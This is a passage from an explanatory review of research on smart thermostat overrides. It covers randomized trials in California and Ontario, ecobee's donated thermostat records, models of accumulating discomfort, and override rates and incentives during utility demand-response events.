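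If the exception is real, the thermostat helped residents do what they had decided to do. Research on another appeal points the same way. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (2026) examined ecobee households after an emergency request to use less heating. The share of thermostats on hold rose by 2 percentage points from about 27%, and the use of ecobee's automation rose by 3 points from about 20%. Some residents may have set those holds to comply, since overriding a schedule can save energy as well as use more.

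### The compliant user

Engineers often predict savings by simulating the same house twice. In one simulation, a smart thermostat follows a schedule designed to save as much energy as possible. In the other, a traditional thermostat keeps the house at one temperature all day. The predicted saving is the difference in energy use. This method assumes that the owner of the smart thermostat never departs from the efficient schedule and that the owner of the traditional thermostat never turns it down before going to work. Ecobee used a constant temperature as the comparison for its advertised saving of up to 23%.

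Brandon and colleagues tested the assumption that users comply against a log of almost 4 million events recorded in 372 homes from July 2012 to January 2013. The median household entered its first scheduled setpoint on the day of installation, and the average home had 3.7 scheduled setpoints a day. Those setpoints averaged 78.9°F for cooling and 63.9°F for heating, both of which use less energy than the 78°F and 68°F that the US Department of Energy recommends.

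But residents also overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, mostly to settings that used more energy. On average, overrides set cooling to 77.5°F and heating to 67.5°F. Heating overrides were most common in the morning and early evening, while cooling overrides became more frequent through the day until about 6 p.m. About three-quarters of the override records were for heating, because most of the log covers autumn and winter.

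The log didn't label overrides, so the researchers inferred them from timing. They treated a temperature change in the first three seconds of a minute as scheduled and any other change as manual. If people press buttons at random moments, this rule misses about 5% of overrides, too few to change the overall findings.

These residents were overriding schedules they had set themselves. No utility or software company had chosen the 64°F they rejected on a cold morning, so conflict with an outside party can't explain much here, though conflict within a household might. A changed preference is more likely, because a thrifty temperature is easier to accept when programming the thermostat than when getting out of bed. Some overrides also made up for the limits of a fixed schedule. A small number of households programmed the heating to about 55°F each morning, which practically turned it off, and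 raised it by hand when they came home at varying times. Each return counts as an override of ten degrees or more towards higher energy use, even though the household may be using the thermostat as it planned and saving energy overall.

The researchers divided the Northern California households with the thermostat by how many setpoints they had scheduled, to test whether non-compliance could explain the missing savings. Households above the median used 0.112 therms less gas a day than the control group, or about 8% less, and the top tenth used 19% less. These savings are close to what manufacturers advertise, but no similar saving appeared for electricity.

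Brandon and colleagues warn that this comparison is not causal, because households chose how to use the device after they received it. They made the comparison to show how an engineer could estimate large savings by assuming that everyone programs the thermostat diligently. Another group in the same table consists of 179 households that were offered a thermostat but had no usable log. These households used 0.177 therms a day more than the control group, or about 12%. The thermostat can hardly have caused this, because 143 of them never got one. If a group mostly without the device can differ from the control group by 12%, an 8% difference among households that programmed it diligently may also reflect the kind of people they are.

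The evidence on overrides is weaker still. Households with fewer overrides than the median used only 2.5% less gas than the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tenth of households with the most overrides used about 32% more, but that group contained only roughly two dozen homes. The researchers also had no record of the thermostats in the control group, where people presumably also turned up the heating when they felt cold. Residents plainly didn't behave like the compliant user the engineers had assumed. It is uncertain how much of the predicted saving their overrides cancelled, because the trial randomised the thermostat and not the ability to override it.

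### An automatic setback in Ontario

In the Ontario trial, Blonz and colleagues, whose discomfort formula appears above, tested a feature that required much less of residents. This part of eco+ precools a home and then applies a setback when electricity is expensive. Every household had owned an ecobee thermostat for at least a year. More than 90% of Ontario households paid time-of-use prices, which on summer weekdays were about twice as high between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. as at night.

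On 6 August 2019, ecobee invited 1,319 randomly chosen households to join eco+, by email and through its app. Another 814 received no invitation. None of the households knew about the experiment, so they were less likely to change their behaviour because they were being studied. About 80% of the invited households joined, but to activate the price feature they had to name their electricity company and confirm that they paid time-of-use prices, and only 367 did.

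Because so many invited households never used the feature, the result depends on which households the analysis includes. An intention-to-treat effect compares all households that received the invitation, whether or not they used the feature, with all those that did not receive it. By that measure, the average setpoint during peak hours rose by 0.40°F. A company needs this figure to predict what an email campaign will achieve, but the figure averages a large change in some homes with no change in most.

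A complier effect is the estimated change in homes that used the feature because of the invitation. The researchers essentially divided the 0.40°F by 0.24, which is how much the invitation raised the share of homes using the feature during the study period. With unrounded figures, this gives 1.68°F. The 0.24 is a little lower than the 28% of invited households that ever activated the feature, because some took a week or more to do so. Brandon and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for households that never installed the California thermostat.

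Among compliers, the air conditioner's compressor ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per peak hour, an 88% reduction from the control group's average of 8.25 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 10 minutes, or 60% to more than 100% of the control group's average. An article from Resources for the Future, the research institute where the study began, reported a reduction of roughly 60%, based on an earlier version of the analysis.

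Dividing by 0.24 also assumes that the invitation changed temperatures only through the price feature, which random assignment doesn't guarantee. Another 701 invited households joined eco+ without activating the price feature and could still use eco+'s other functions, such as the adjustment for humidity. If those functions also raised setpoints, the estimate for the price feature includes their effect. This error is probably small, because setpoints changed almost entirely during the peak-price hours.

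Setpoints rose much more than discomfort, which increased by only about 0.2°F on average at peak hours by the researchers' measure. The gap arises because a house takes time to warm up and the measure counts only hours in which a sensor detected motion. When Blonz and colleagues divided the homes into thirds by how much motion their sensors had detected in July, discomfort increased by 0.59°F in the homes where people were most often present and by about zero in the others. Compressors ran 6 to 9 minutes less per hour in all three groups.

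The researchers call this a "win-win" for two-thirds of the households. They acknowledge that part of this result comes from the formula. The gain is still real, because few residents would defend cooling an empty house at the most expensive time of day.

### Consent, inertia or absence

When Ontario residents overrode their thermostats, they cancelled the setback completely. In peak hours without an override, compliers' setpoints were 1.71°F higher than they would otherwise have been. In hours with an override, they were 0.40°F lower, a change indistinguishable from zero. The saving in compressor time fell from 7.3 minutes an hour to 0.8, but the estimate of that difference is too imprecise to rule out chance.

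Blonz and colleagues report such overrides on only about 5% of days, rising to just over 6% when the outdoor temperature passed 80°F and falling to 2.8% when it stayed below 70°F. They count only manual changes made between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and leave out any day on which a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. A resident who disliked the schedule enough to leave the thermostat on a permanent hold would therefore not count as overriding it. Before the trial, manual settings were in force for an average of about 20 minutes in every hour.

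The 5% also comes from before the invitation, when eco+ had not yet changed anything, so it measures how often residents overrode their own schedules. It cannot show by itself how they reacted to the new setbacks. The setpoint figures are better evidence of that reaction. Compliers' setpoints rose by 1.68°F across all peak hours, nearly as much as in the hours without an override, so overrides must have been in effect for only a small share of the time.

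Absence explains some of this. Motion sensors in the control group detected somebody in only about half of peak hours. Someone at work until 5 p.m. has no reason to override a setback that ends at 5 p.m., and may never learn that it happened.

Inertia may explain the rest. Most eco+ households began with the savings slider at its default of 4, and 72% of all households were at the same level in late January 2020 as on their first day. On a typical day, fewer than 10 of roughly 1,100 households moved the slider. The 72% may include households that changed the level and later changed it back. More importantly, the air-conditioning season ended around the start of October, so households had no cooling setbacks to object to for most of that period.

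Blonz and colleagues argue that default bias, the tendency to stay with whatever setting one is given, cannot fully explain why residents left setbacks alone. People do sometimes override, so the effort must be small enough to overcome. Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode the thermostat at least once. In the summer before eco+, indoor temperatures moved quickly away from residents' usual preference shortly before an override, and sensors detected more motion. This pattern suggests that people overrode the thermostat when they came home to a warm house or gradually became too warm. If most residents know how to override and tend to do so when they are uncomfortable, those who left a setback alone were probably not very uncomfortable.

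The argument is sound but incomplete, because lowering the temperature on a hot afternoon is much easier than changing the slider. To change the slider, a resident has to know that it exists, remember what it controls and realise that it caused the warm room. Frequent temperature adjustments don't show that residents had considered the slider.

The slider records provide only modest evidence against inertia. Of the households that began at the default level of 4, 69% ended there, while 77% of those that began at another level ended where they started. If the default had strongly influenced people, those who began at 4 should have been more likely to stay. Most people who had a level of their own kept it, so staying put is not in itself a sign of inattention. The evidence is modest because people who pick their own setting may be surer of what they want. Among the 318 households that ended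 at a different level, 55% had moved towards comfort and 45% towards savings, which suggests that the default was not far too aggressive for most of them. Only 76 households, about 7%, switched the feature off by moving the slider down to 1.

People who were at home are the most likely to have consented, since they could feel the change. But the temperature rose by only about half a degree for them, and some may not have noticed. Even those who knowingly accepted this increase might not accept the full 4°F that eco+ can apply. The wider objection that designers should not treat silence as agreement at all is discussed with the attempts to learn from overrides.

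### The implied price of discomfort

Blonz and colleagues used the same results to estimate how households trade comfort for money. They began with the reduction in compressor time over a whole day, about 47 minutes. An average Ontario air conditioner uses between 1.63 and 2.18 kilowatt-hours in that time, depending on its efficiency. At the peak price of 13.4 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, the reduction saves C$0.22–0.29 a day.

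Next they measured what the saving cost in comfort. In the homes where people were most often present, the feature moved the temperature away from the preferred level by 0.51°F on average between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The figure is 0.59°F if one takes the largest deviation in each hour. Dividing the smaller saving by the larger discomfort, and the larger saving by the smaller discomfort, gives the range:

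C$0.22 ÷ 0.59 = C$0.37 per degree

C$0.29 ÷ 0.51 = C$0.57 per degree

A "degree" here means an average of one degree over a twelve-hour day, so dividing by twelve gives about 3 to 5 cents per degree-hour, the unit of λ in the earlier examples. A designer could use that number directly in a comfort penalty.

That would be a mistake without further evidence, because the number is a price only if residents knew roughly how much warmer the house became and how much they saved. Eco+ didn't present the choice in those terms, and C$0.25 a day is easy to overlook on a monthly bill. The person who felt the heat may also not have been the one who paid the bill.

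Even for a fully informed household, the result is only an upper bound on the payment it would require. A resident who accepts half a degree of warmth for C$0.25 might have accepted it for C$0.10, or for nothing.

It also depends on several assumptions about measurement:

- The researchers had no electricity bills, so they assumed that air conditioners in the trial matched the provincial average.
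- They valued all the saved electricity at the peak price, although precooling shifts some use into cheaper hours.
- They applied the average saving to homes where people were often present. The similar reductions in compressor time across the three groups make this reasonable.
- They relied on July setpoints to measure preferences, with the weakness noted earlier.

The published range also leaves out most of the statistical uncertainty. The 90% range for the 0.51°F runs from 0.21 to 0.81°F, and using those values instead of the central estimates gives a price of about C$0.27 to C$1.38 per degree. The estimate comes from only about 120 homes, a third of the 367 households that activated the feature. Because the deviations were so small, it is also of little use for larger ones, which a quadratic penalty would price much higher.

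### Why the trials came out differently

The two electricity results are compatible. Blonz and colleagues estimate that eco+ saves 152–203 kilowatt-hours over a summer, which is 1.5–2.0% of the electricity an average home in the California trial used in a year. That is well inside the range the California trial could not exclude, so its researchers might well have missed an equal saving from the Honeywell thermostats. The percentages look so different because the Ontario researchers measured air conditioning on weekdays in August and September, while the California researchers measured all household electricity use year-round.

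The difference between the California and Ontario override figures is smaller than it looks. The California figure of 1.7 overrides a day covers all hours, while the Ontario figure of 5% is the share of days with at least one override in a six-hour window. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) found an average of 0.9 manual changes a day in another 1,401 households, each with a single occupant, with peaks in the middle of the morning and in the evening. The Ontario window would miss the evening peak completely.

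Season probably widened the gap. Most of the California overrides were for heating, often in a house that the schedule had allowed to get cold overnight or during the day. Override setpoints differed from scheduled ones by an average of about 3.6°F for heating and only 1.4°F for cooling. Ontario residents had mild late-summer weather, and their indoor temperatures barely changed. They overrode more often on hot days, so people in a hotter climate would probably override the same feature more often.

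Blonz and colleagues point to prices and the age of the technology. More than 90% of the California households paid tiered rates, which rise once a household has used a certain amount of electricity but do not vary by time of day, so an override at 6 p.m. cost no more than one at 6 a.m. Residents in Ontario had a financial reason to let the house warm up before 5 p.m. But the control group there had the same prices and thermostats, and its air conditioners still ran for about 8 minutes in each peak hour. Prices may have made residents more willing to enable the feature, but prices alone had not led people to make this change.

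Brandon and colleagues maintain that their 2012 thermostat had all the core features of later ones, and in one sense it did, since residents could schedule it and control it remotely. But it didn't raise the setpoint in response to a price, so households had to decide on every saving and stick to it. With eco+, households made one decision and the software automated the rest. Residents who did nothing kept their own schedule in California but kept the setback in Ontario, so the same mixture of attention, habit and indifference could produce a failure in one trial and a success in the other.

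This difference in what happens when residents do nothing seems the most convincing explanation, but the trials can't separate it from the effect of prices, because households in Ontario had both automation and time-of-use rates and those in California had neither. A trial that gave automatic setbacks to households on flat rates would show how many people tolerate them when they have nothing to gain on their bills.

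## Everyday overrides in thermostat records

Most overrides happen outside experiments and demand-response events. Researchers know about them mainly from Donate Your Data, an ecobee programme whose members share their thermostats' records for research. Méndez and colleagues know of no other manufacturer that shares records of individual devices in this way.

### What the thermostat logs

Ecobee started its Donate Your Data programme in 2015. Customers join by turning on a switch in the app's account menu. The programme covered about 50,000 thermostats by mid-2018 (Meier, Ueno and colleagues, 2019, *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?*). By March 2026 it had more than 200,000 participants, according to an interview on ecobee's website (Gill and Arcilla, 2026, *How ecobee's Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role*).

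Besides the five-minute readings of setpoints, indoor conditions and running time, the thermostat logs motion and what produced the current setpoint, such as a schedule, a demand-response event or a manual change. Researchers therefore don't have to infer overrides from their timing, as they had to in the California trial. Ecobee adds the outdoor temperature and facts about the home, including its city, floor area, age and number of occupants.

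A five-minute logging interval is still coarse. If a resident lowers the setpoint from 76°F to 72°F halfway through an interval, the log records the average, 74°F, which nobody chose. Researchers have to infer the real setting.

The log doesn't record who pressed the button or why. A motion sensor can detect that somebody is home but not who, and it often misses people. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, by Michael Kane and Kunind Sharma, cites a test in which such sensors detected people only 33% of the time when they were present. Meier and colleagues add that the data don't include incomes or show which occupants are babies or elderly people.

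Not knowing who made a change matters most when members of a household disagree about the temperature, because the log would contain only the setpoint of whoever won. In Ohio State University's *First look at thermostat wars suggests women may be losing these battles*, the researcher Nicole Sintov reports that women in her study were uncomfortable more often than men, and suggests that they may be losing these arguments.

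The participants are volunteers, so they may differ from other households. Meier and colleagues compared 8,575 early participants with a US government survey designed to represent the country's homes. The volunteers' homes were only 4% larger on average and similar in age, and slightly fewer were in the Northeast. The researchers expected the volunteers to have higher incomes and more technical skill. Méndez and colleagues describe the programme's sample as skewed towards newer and larger homes and richer households.

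People who share their thermostat data may have different habits from other owners, even if their houses are similar. They had to explore the app to find the data-sharing switch, so people who never touch their thermostats are probably underrepresented. Researchers narrow the sample further because they need overrides to study. Kane and Sharma kept only homes with at least ten manual changes, so their results apply to people who override their thermostats rather than to thermostat owners in general.

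### How soon people override

Kane and Sharma had records from 27,764 thermostats but focused on about 1,400 homes whose owners reported living alone. For each manual change, they measured the time since the previous setpoint change, scheduled or manual. They counted only cases where the resident seemed to have been home throughout and acted within two hours. Half of the 2°F overrides came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F overrides came within about 15 minutes. The results were almost the same for the whole dataset.

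The degrees in these figures are the size of the resident's own change, and the figures leave out everyone who didn't override within two hours. They therefore don't measure how long people will tolerate a setback of 2°F or 8°F. Suppose a thermostat makes 100 scheduled changes and the resident overrides ten of them within two hours, five of those in the first half hour. The median delay is then about 30 minutes, even though 95 of the changes were still in force after half an hour.

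The size of a large override is probably a poor measure of discomfort, though Kane and Sharma treated it as one. In the houses Mulayim and colleagues studied, the room with the thermostat took an average of 47 minutes to warm by 2°F with the cooling off. If a resident lowers the setpoint by 8°F only 15 minutes after it last changed, that change is unlikely to have made them 8°F too warm. They may have been cooking, or they may believe that a lower number cools the room faster. Almost a quarter of the overrides came within ten minutes of a setpoint change, before the room could warm or cool much. Kane and Sharma suggest that these residents noticed or anticipated the new setting.

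The size of an override is also a poor predictor of its timing. In Sharma's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, a fitted curve that used override size to predict delay had a typical error of 55–58 minutes. Assuming a 90-minute delay for every override increased the error by only six or seven minutes.

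More than half of the manual changes replaced an earlier manual setpoint rather than a scheduled one. In a one-person home, this usually means the occupant was correcting their own earlier choice. After a first manual change, about 52% of users made one more and 20% made several in a row. Kane and Sharma attribute the repeated changes to the mistaken belief that a lower setpoint cools a home faster, and the single corrections to people misjudging what would feel comfortable. The log isn't enough to confirm either explanation. If people find a comfortable setting by trial and error, the last setpoint in a series is better evidence of what they want than the first.

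Some overrides also reduce heating or cooling. In the one-person homes, 58% of manual changes in the cooling season and 57% in the heating season increased energy use, and the rest saved energy. Some residents may have made the energy-saving changes because the air conditioning had made them too cold, and others because they were going to bed, leaving home or trying to save money.

### Discomfort that builds up

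In the dissertation, Sharma developed a model called thermal frustration theory, in which discomfort accumulates until the person acts. At each time step k, the model calculates frustration as:

Fₖ = (α × Fₖ₋₁ + β × (Tₖ − Tc)) × mₖ

Tₖ is the indoor temperature and Tc is the temperature at which the person is comfortable. The memory factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier frustration that remains, and β is the weight of the current discomfort. mₖ is 1 if the sensors detect motion and 0 otherwise, so frustration returns to zero when the person leaves. The model predicts an override when F passes the person's threshold.

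Suppose α is 0.9, β is 1, the threshold is 10 and each step lasts five minutes. In a room 2°F too warm, frustration rises from 2 to 3.8, then 5.4, and passes 10 at the seventh step, after 35 minutes. At 4°F too warm, it passes 10 after 15 minutes. At 1°F too warm, it approaches 10 but never exceeds it, so the person never overrides.

If discomfort works like this, an override reflects how long the resident has been hot as well as the temperature at that moment. The resident of the imagined house overrode the thermostat at 6:10 p.m., when the living room was at 78°F. A controller that took 78°F as the resident's limit might cap the next event at 77°F. But the resident might have been content with 78°F for 20 minutes and might override 77°F if it lasted all evening. They may also have chosen 73°F because they had been hot for half an hour, and may want a different temperature at 9 p.m.

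The model also differs from a linear degree-hour penalty, which scores twelve hours at 1°F too warm the same as two hours at 6°F too warm. With the numbers above, the occupant never overrides the thermostat at 1°F too warm, but does so after ten minutes at 6°F. The results differ because the model's memory factor makes earlier discomfort fade, while the penalty keeps counting it in full.

The evidence for the model is weak. Sharma fitted it to data from 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each and compared it with two simpler theories. In one, people override when the temperature leaves their comfort zone. In the other, they override after a fixed delay, whatever the temperature.

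Sharma tested how well each theory separated moments with an override from moments without one. The area under the curve was 49.4% for thermal frustration, 47.1% for the comfort zone and 39.0% for the fixed delay. Random guessing scores 50% on the usual version of this measure. On a second measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, all three scored about 0.1, with the comfort zone slightly ahead. Sharma presents thermal frustration as the better predictor in the abstract, but concedes in the discussion that the results can't establish this.

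These scores exclude overrides that Sharma classified as routine. Somebody who turns the heating down at 11 p.m. every night is following a habit, largely regardless of the temperature. Sharma used the time of day to estimate the probability that an override was routine, compared it with the probability that discomfort caused it, and kept the overrides for which discomfort was more likely. Separating the two makes sense, but the method is partly circular because it removes the overrides that fit the discomfort model worst and then tests the model on the rest.

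More data of the same kind may not be enough. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, a follow-up from Northeastern University with more than 100,000 thermostats, found that a single model for everyone predicted overrides extremely poorly. Dividing people into an intermediate number of groups improved the predictions significantly, but dividing them into many small groups left too few overrides in each. It remains plausible that discomfort accumulates, partly because most people will sit through a few warm minutes, but the thermostat records neither confirm this nor rule it out.

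### What overrides cost

Holds are common, as the records from Ontario and from the winter conservation appeal showed. Méndez and colleagues, citing earlier analyses of thermostat records, report that roughly 60% of users rely on schedules.

Brent Huchuk, William O'Brien and Scott Sanner used ecobee records to test the common belief that overrides waste a lot of energy. Huchuk explains in ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021) that overrides affected heating and cooling time less than people tend to assume. Only a small group of users kept their thermostats permanently overridden without ever changing the setpoint.

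This may be partly because overrides in opposite directions cancel out. If 58 of every 100 overrides increase energy use and 42 reduce it by similar amounts for similar lengths of time, the net effect is that of 16 overrides.

Huchuk and colleagues had also hoped to predict overrides from the conditions that repeatedly led to them in each home, but those conditions varied widely, and most thermostats had few overrides to learn from. This makes it hard for a designer to infer a missing preference from the log. Even if a baby's room overheats every sunny afternoon, most homes may have too few overrides for the pattern to show.

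*The Impact of Climate Change* (Blair, Alizamir and Wang, 2026), published in *Management Science*, used pre-pandemic ecobee records to compare households within the same city. Households that frequently overrode their schedules held the new setpoint for long periods, then returned only part of the way to the scheduled one. As a result, they could use more energy than households that kept to their schedules.

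Blair calls this "human inertia". In Gill and Arcilla's interview, he describes someone who comes in on a hot day, sets a low hold, wrongly believing it will cool the house faster, and then forgets about it. The hold may stay in place for weeks.

The incomplete return suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. A person who had only forgotten a hold would presumably return fully to the schedule on noticing it. Someone who goes from a scheduled 76°F to a hold at 72°F, and later settles at 74°F, may have found the schedule too warm. The log would then reflect both a lapse of attention and a real preference, without clearly separating them.

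The two studies' findings are compatible because Huchuk and colleagues looked at a wide range of users, while Blair, Alizamir and Wang focused on those who override often. Neither study assigned overrides at random, so some of the extra energy use may come from households that prefer their homes cooler in summer and warmer in winter and would use more energy with any thermostat.

Blair, Alizamir and Wang also found that auto mode, in which the thermostat selects heating or cooling automatically, raises energy consumption. According to an article from UVA Darden, the business school where Alizamir teaches, people who choose the mode by hand tend to switch the system off in spring and autumn, whereas in auto mode it keeps running and alternates between heating and cooling.

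Auto mode keeps the temperature between two setpoints in all seasons. People who switch the system off in April seem to also want to save money by letting the temperature drift in mild weather. Auto mode doesn't account for that preference, but a comfortable house is unlikely to prompt anyone to override the thermostat. A fault in the objective that costs money without causing discomfort can therefore continue for years without appearing in the override log.

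### Proposed changes to thermostats

Alizamir proposes several changes to thermostats, which the researchers have shared with the company:

- Remind residents when a hold has lasted a long time.
- End holds automatically after a certain period.
- Start heating or cooling gradually before people come home, so that they don't walk into an uncomfortable house and set a hold.
- Remove auto mode.

The first two proposals limit how long an override lasts. Huchuk also recommends this, since reducing the effects of overrides may work better than trying to prevent them. The third proposal addresses the cause of the override, if the thermostat can predict when people will return.

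Ending holds automatically risks canceling settings that residents still want. Ecobee thermostats let a manual setting last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or indefinitely, and some people deliberately choose the last option. A household with a newborn may want 74°F day and night for three months, and a thermostat that returned to 64°F every time the house seemed empty would override that choice. A reminder is safer because it lets the resident decide whether to keep the hold. The designer also learns that residents who confirm the hold still want it and that those who cancel it had probably forgotten it. If residents ignore the reminder, the designer can't tell whether they still want the hold, but it stays in place.

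The case for removing auto mode is weaker. People may choose auto mode because they want a steady temperature all year, and that preference, rather than the mode, may be why they use more energy. Without auto mode, they would have to switch between heating and cooling by hand on days with a cold morning and a hot afternoon. Widening the gap between the heating and cooling setpoints in mild weather might save much of the same energy. All four proposals need a trial, because the study behind them only observed how people used existing thermostats.

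### Schedules called "turtle" and "flex alert"

Some households rewrite the schedule instead of overriding it. The names they give the new schedules are the closest thing in the records to a stated reason. Méndez and colleagues sorted these names by apparent purpose. The largest group, with 98 names, concerned electricity prices and the grid. It included "peak cost" and "flex alert", the name of California's public appeals to save power. Other names referred to a person, a room or an activity, and two, "puppy" and "turtle", referred to pets.

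These purposes include saving money as well as comfort. Someone who writes a "peak cost" schedule wants the thermostat to save money at particular hours, which the factory schedules don't do.

The names also predicted how long the equipment ran, after the researchers adjusted for outdoor temperature, year and type of household. Schedules named after solar power had about five more minutes of cooling per hour, which is consistent with households precooling while their panels produce power. Schedules named after pets had about six more minutes of heating per hour, but there were only two such names, so that figure may come from very few homes.

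The 63.4% of households in the factory-schedule group are harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that these households never reconfigured their thermostats, but they defined the group partly by its schedule names, and a household can change the temperature for Home without renaming it. Forty other households used only factory names but set the heating to about 65°F for Home, 60°F for Sleep and 58°F for Away, well below ecobee's defaults of 69, 67 and 64°F.

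Meier and colleagues had already found that average setpoints across the programme were lower than the factory defaults both in winter, which saves energy, and in summer, which uses more. These averages may include manual changes as well as reprogrammed schedules, but they suggest that many owners who never made up a schedule name still chose a temperature.

This group's setpoints didn't change in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Méndez and colleagues take this as confirmation that the households are rigid. A simpler explanation for many of them is that their thermostats had no Away schedule and were already set for somebody to be home all day, so the households had nothing to correct. Until 2021, more than half of all devices in the sample used only Home and Sleep.

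The size of the group is also uncertain. The researchers drew their sample from 15,521 devices and reported a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That margin assumes random selection, but they favoured devices with the longest and most complete records. Owners who keep one thermostat connected for years may have more settled habits than other owners.

### Which causes the records can separate

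Ordinary records are most useful for finding missing or misweighted preferences. If a resident lowers the bedroom temperature at 10 p.m. on most nights, the schedule probably lacks something they want. A new schedule with a descriptive name is better evidence, because the resident has written the preference down. But both signs are rare, because most homes have few overrides and most people never add a name.

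Thermostat records can reveal a change in preference when it follows something the thermostat also records, such as the weather, but not when it follows guests, illness or a change of mood. *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation* (Ge and Ho, 2017) used data from more than 60,000 thermostats and found that people's preferred indoor temperatures adapt to the temperature outdoors. A setpoint that correctly reflected a household's preference in the first hot week of June may therefore be wrong by August.

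Conflicts within a household are almost impossible to identify from thermostat records. If the setpoint goes down at 7 p.m. and up again at 7:20, two people may disagree, or one person may have lowered it too far. Kane and Sharma found that people took about as long to override the thermostat in the whole dataset as in one-person homes, and concluded that social factors had little effect. But they compared only how quickly somebody acted, and two people who disagree could act as quickly as one person who is uncomfortable.

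Mistakes are only slightly easier to find. A resident who chooses a very low setpoint and soon reverses it may believe that a lower setpoint cools the house faster, but may also just be using trial and error. If nobody reverses a mistake, it looks the same in the log as a lasting preference.

A forgotten hold can dominate thermostat data even though it no longer reflects what the resident wants. Suppose a resident sets 72°F on a hot Saturday and leaves it there for three weeks. The thermostat logs 6,048 five-minute records at 72°F from one button press. That press is evidence of what the resident wanted that Saturday, but the later records show only that nobody has changed the setting since.

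The error can then enter the objective itself, for example if a designer averages past setpoints to estimate a preferred temperature, as the Ontario researchers did. Suppose the schedule sets 76°F at 3 p.m. on Tuesdays, but a forgotten hold keeps the house at 72°F on two of the month's four Tuesdays. That method would give a preferred temperature of 74°F, which was not in the schedule and which the resident never chose.

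## Overrides during demand-response events

When a resident changes the thermostat on an ordinary day, researchers often can't tell what the resident was rejecting. This is clearer during a demand-response event, because a utility or its contractor changes the setpoint at a known time, by a known amount and for its own purposes.

### From notice to rebound

Southern California Edison's Smart Energy Program is fairly typical. Under the *Smart Energy Program Terms and Conditions*, the utility alerts a contractor up to 20 minutes before an event, and the contractor notifies the customer and adjusts the thermostat. Some other programmes give notice a day ahead. In certain cases the contractor first precools the home by lowering the setpoint 2 degrees for up to an hour. During the event, it raises the setpoint by up to 4 degrees. Events can last up to six hours, and the utility can call up to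 180 hours of them a year. The customer can override at any time by choosing another temperature.

Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026) reports on a trial with the Ontario utility Hydro One that compared electricity use in enrolled and non-enrolled households on hot days in the summer of 2024. In the last hour before an event, enrolled households used 12% more electricity than the others, probably because of precooling. They then used 35% less in the first hour of the event, 30% less in the second and 20% less in the third.

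After the event, electricity use rebounded as air conditioners removed the heat that had built up. Enrolled households used 15% more electricity in the first hour and 17% more in the second, and their use stayed high for about seven hours. During the event, an average home saved about 1.69 kilowatt-hours over three hours. The extra use in the hour before the event and the first three hours after it came to 1.07 kilowatt-hours, or 63% of that saving, and the rebound continued for several more hours. The event therefore mostly moved electricity use to other hours, which is what a utility short of power at 5 p.m. wants.

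An override ends a home's saving early. It also brings the rebound forward into the hours the utility is trying to relieve.

### Whose objective, and for what pay

Southern California Edison bids the programme into the state's wholesale electricity market and calls events when the market accepts its bids, according to the utility's *Program Year 2025 Load Impact Reports Executive Summary* (2026). *Smart Energy Program*, the utility's page of answers for customers, lists emergencies, overworked grids, high wholesale prices and tests as reasons for an event. The setback warms the home equally in each case, but a resident who would gladly put up with 79°F to prevent a blackout may feel differently about a test.

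This objective accounts for the household's comfort only through limits on degrees and hours and through the right to override. Customers get $75 for signing up and about 41 cents for each day they stay enrolled from June to September, which adds up to $50 for the summer. If the utility used all 180 hours, the $50 would come to 28 cents per hour of setback. The daily credit depends on enrolment, so customers don't lose any of it by overriding an event. However, the utility may remove customers who override every event of the year within the first hour.

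Other programmes put a price on the override itself. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes one run by Sacramento's municipal utility. Standard customers receive $25 at the end of the summer. A smaller group instead pays 2 cents less per kilowatt-hour outside peak periods and 50 cents more during events. For these customers, running a 3-kilowatt air conditioner for an hour during an event adds $1.50 to the bill.

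Customers with the event price cut their use by 0.98 kilowatts on average, compared with 0.74 kilowatts for the others. In the fourth hour, customers with the event price cut about twice as much as the others. Fewer overrides could explain the difference, but so could better insulation or turning off other appliances. The utility had also picked most of the customers with the event price because their usual habits would already lower their bills on the new rates, so Liddell and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

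The American Public Power Association reports a stricter rule in Massachusetts, where households must take part in every event in a month to qualify for the payment. More than 70% take part in a typical event. The rule discourages the first override, but a resident who overrides an event on 3 July has no financial reason to comply for the rest of the month.

People also seem to enroll for the money. In the Hydro One trial, researchers randomly assigned postcodes to receive postcards about financial rewards, environmental benefits or ease of use. About 7 in 10,000 customers enrolled after the rewards postcard, compared with about 3 in 10,000 after the environmental one. Both rates are low, partly because many recipients had no suitable thermostat, but the difference is statistically significant. If most participants joined for the credit rather than to help the grid, an override during an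 event doesn't necessarily mean that they have changed their minds about anything.

### How often people override

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,389 connected thermostats in North America during the summer of 2019. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The study counted an override when a user interrupted an event before its scheduled end, and the override rate was 12.9%.

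*Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) found a much higher override rate in ecobee's donated records. Users overrode 35% of direct load control events, which raised energy use at peak times.

A third study of ecobee data shows that differences in counting can produce a gap of this size. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,509 summer events up to 2019 on 990 thermostats from a mostly Canadian dataset, counting an event once for each home that received it. Users interrupted about 13% of these, almost exactly the rate Sarran and colleagues found. But Tomat and colleagues also counted events that began during a manual hold, after which the thermostat returned to the hold instead of the schedule. Including these raised the share of "adjusted" events to 38.5%.

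Tomat and colleagues suggest that residents set these holds in anticipation, because they had received notice a day ahead. Some probably did, but manual settings were in force a quarter to a third of the time anyway in the winter appeal and the Ontario trial. The quarter of homes on hold at the start of an event is therefore roughly the share one would expect if nobody had read the notice.

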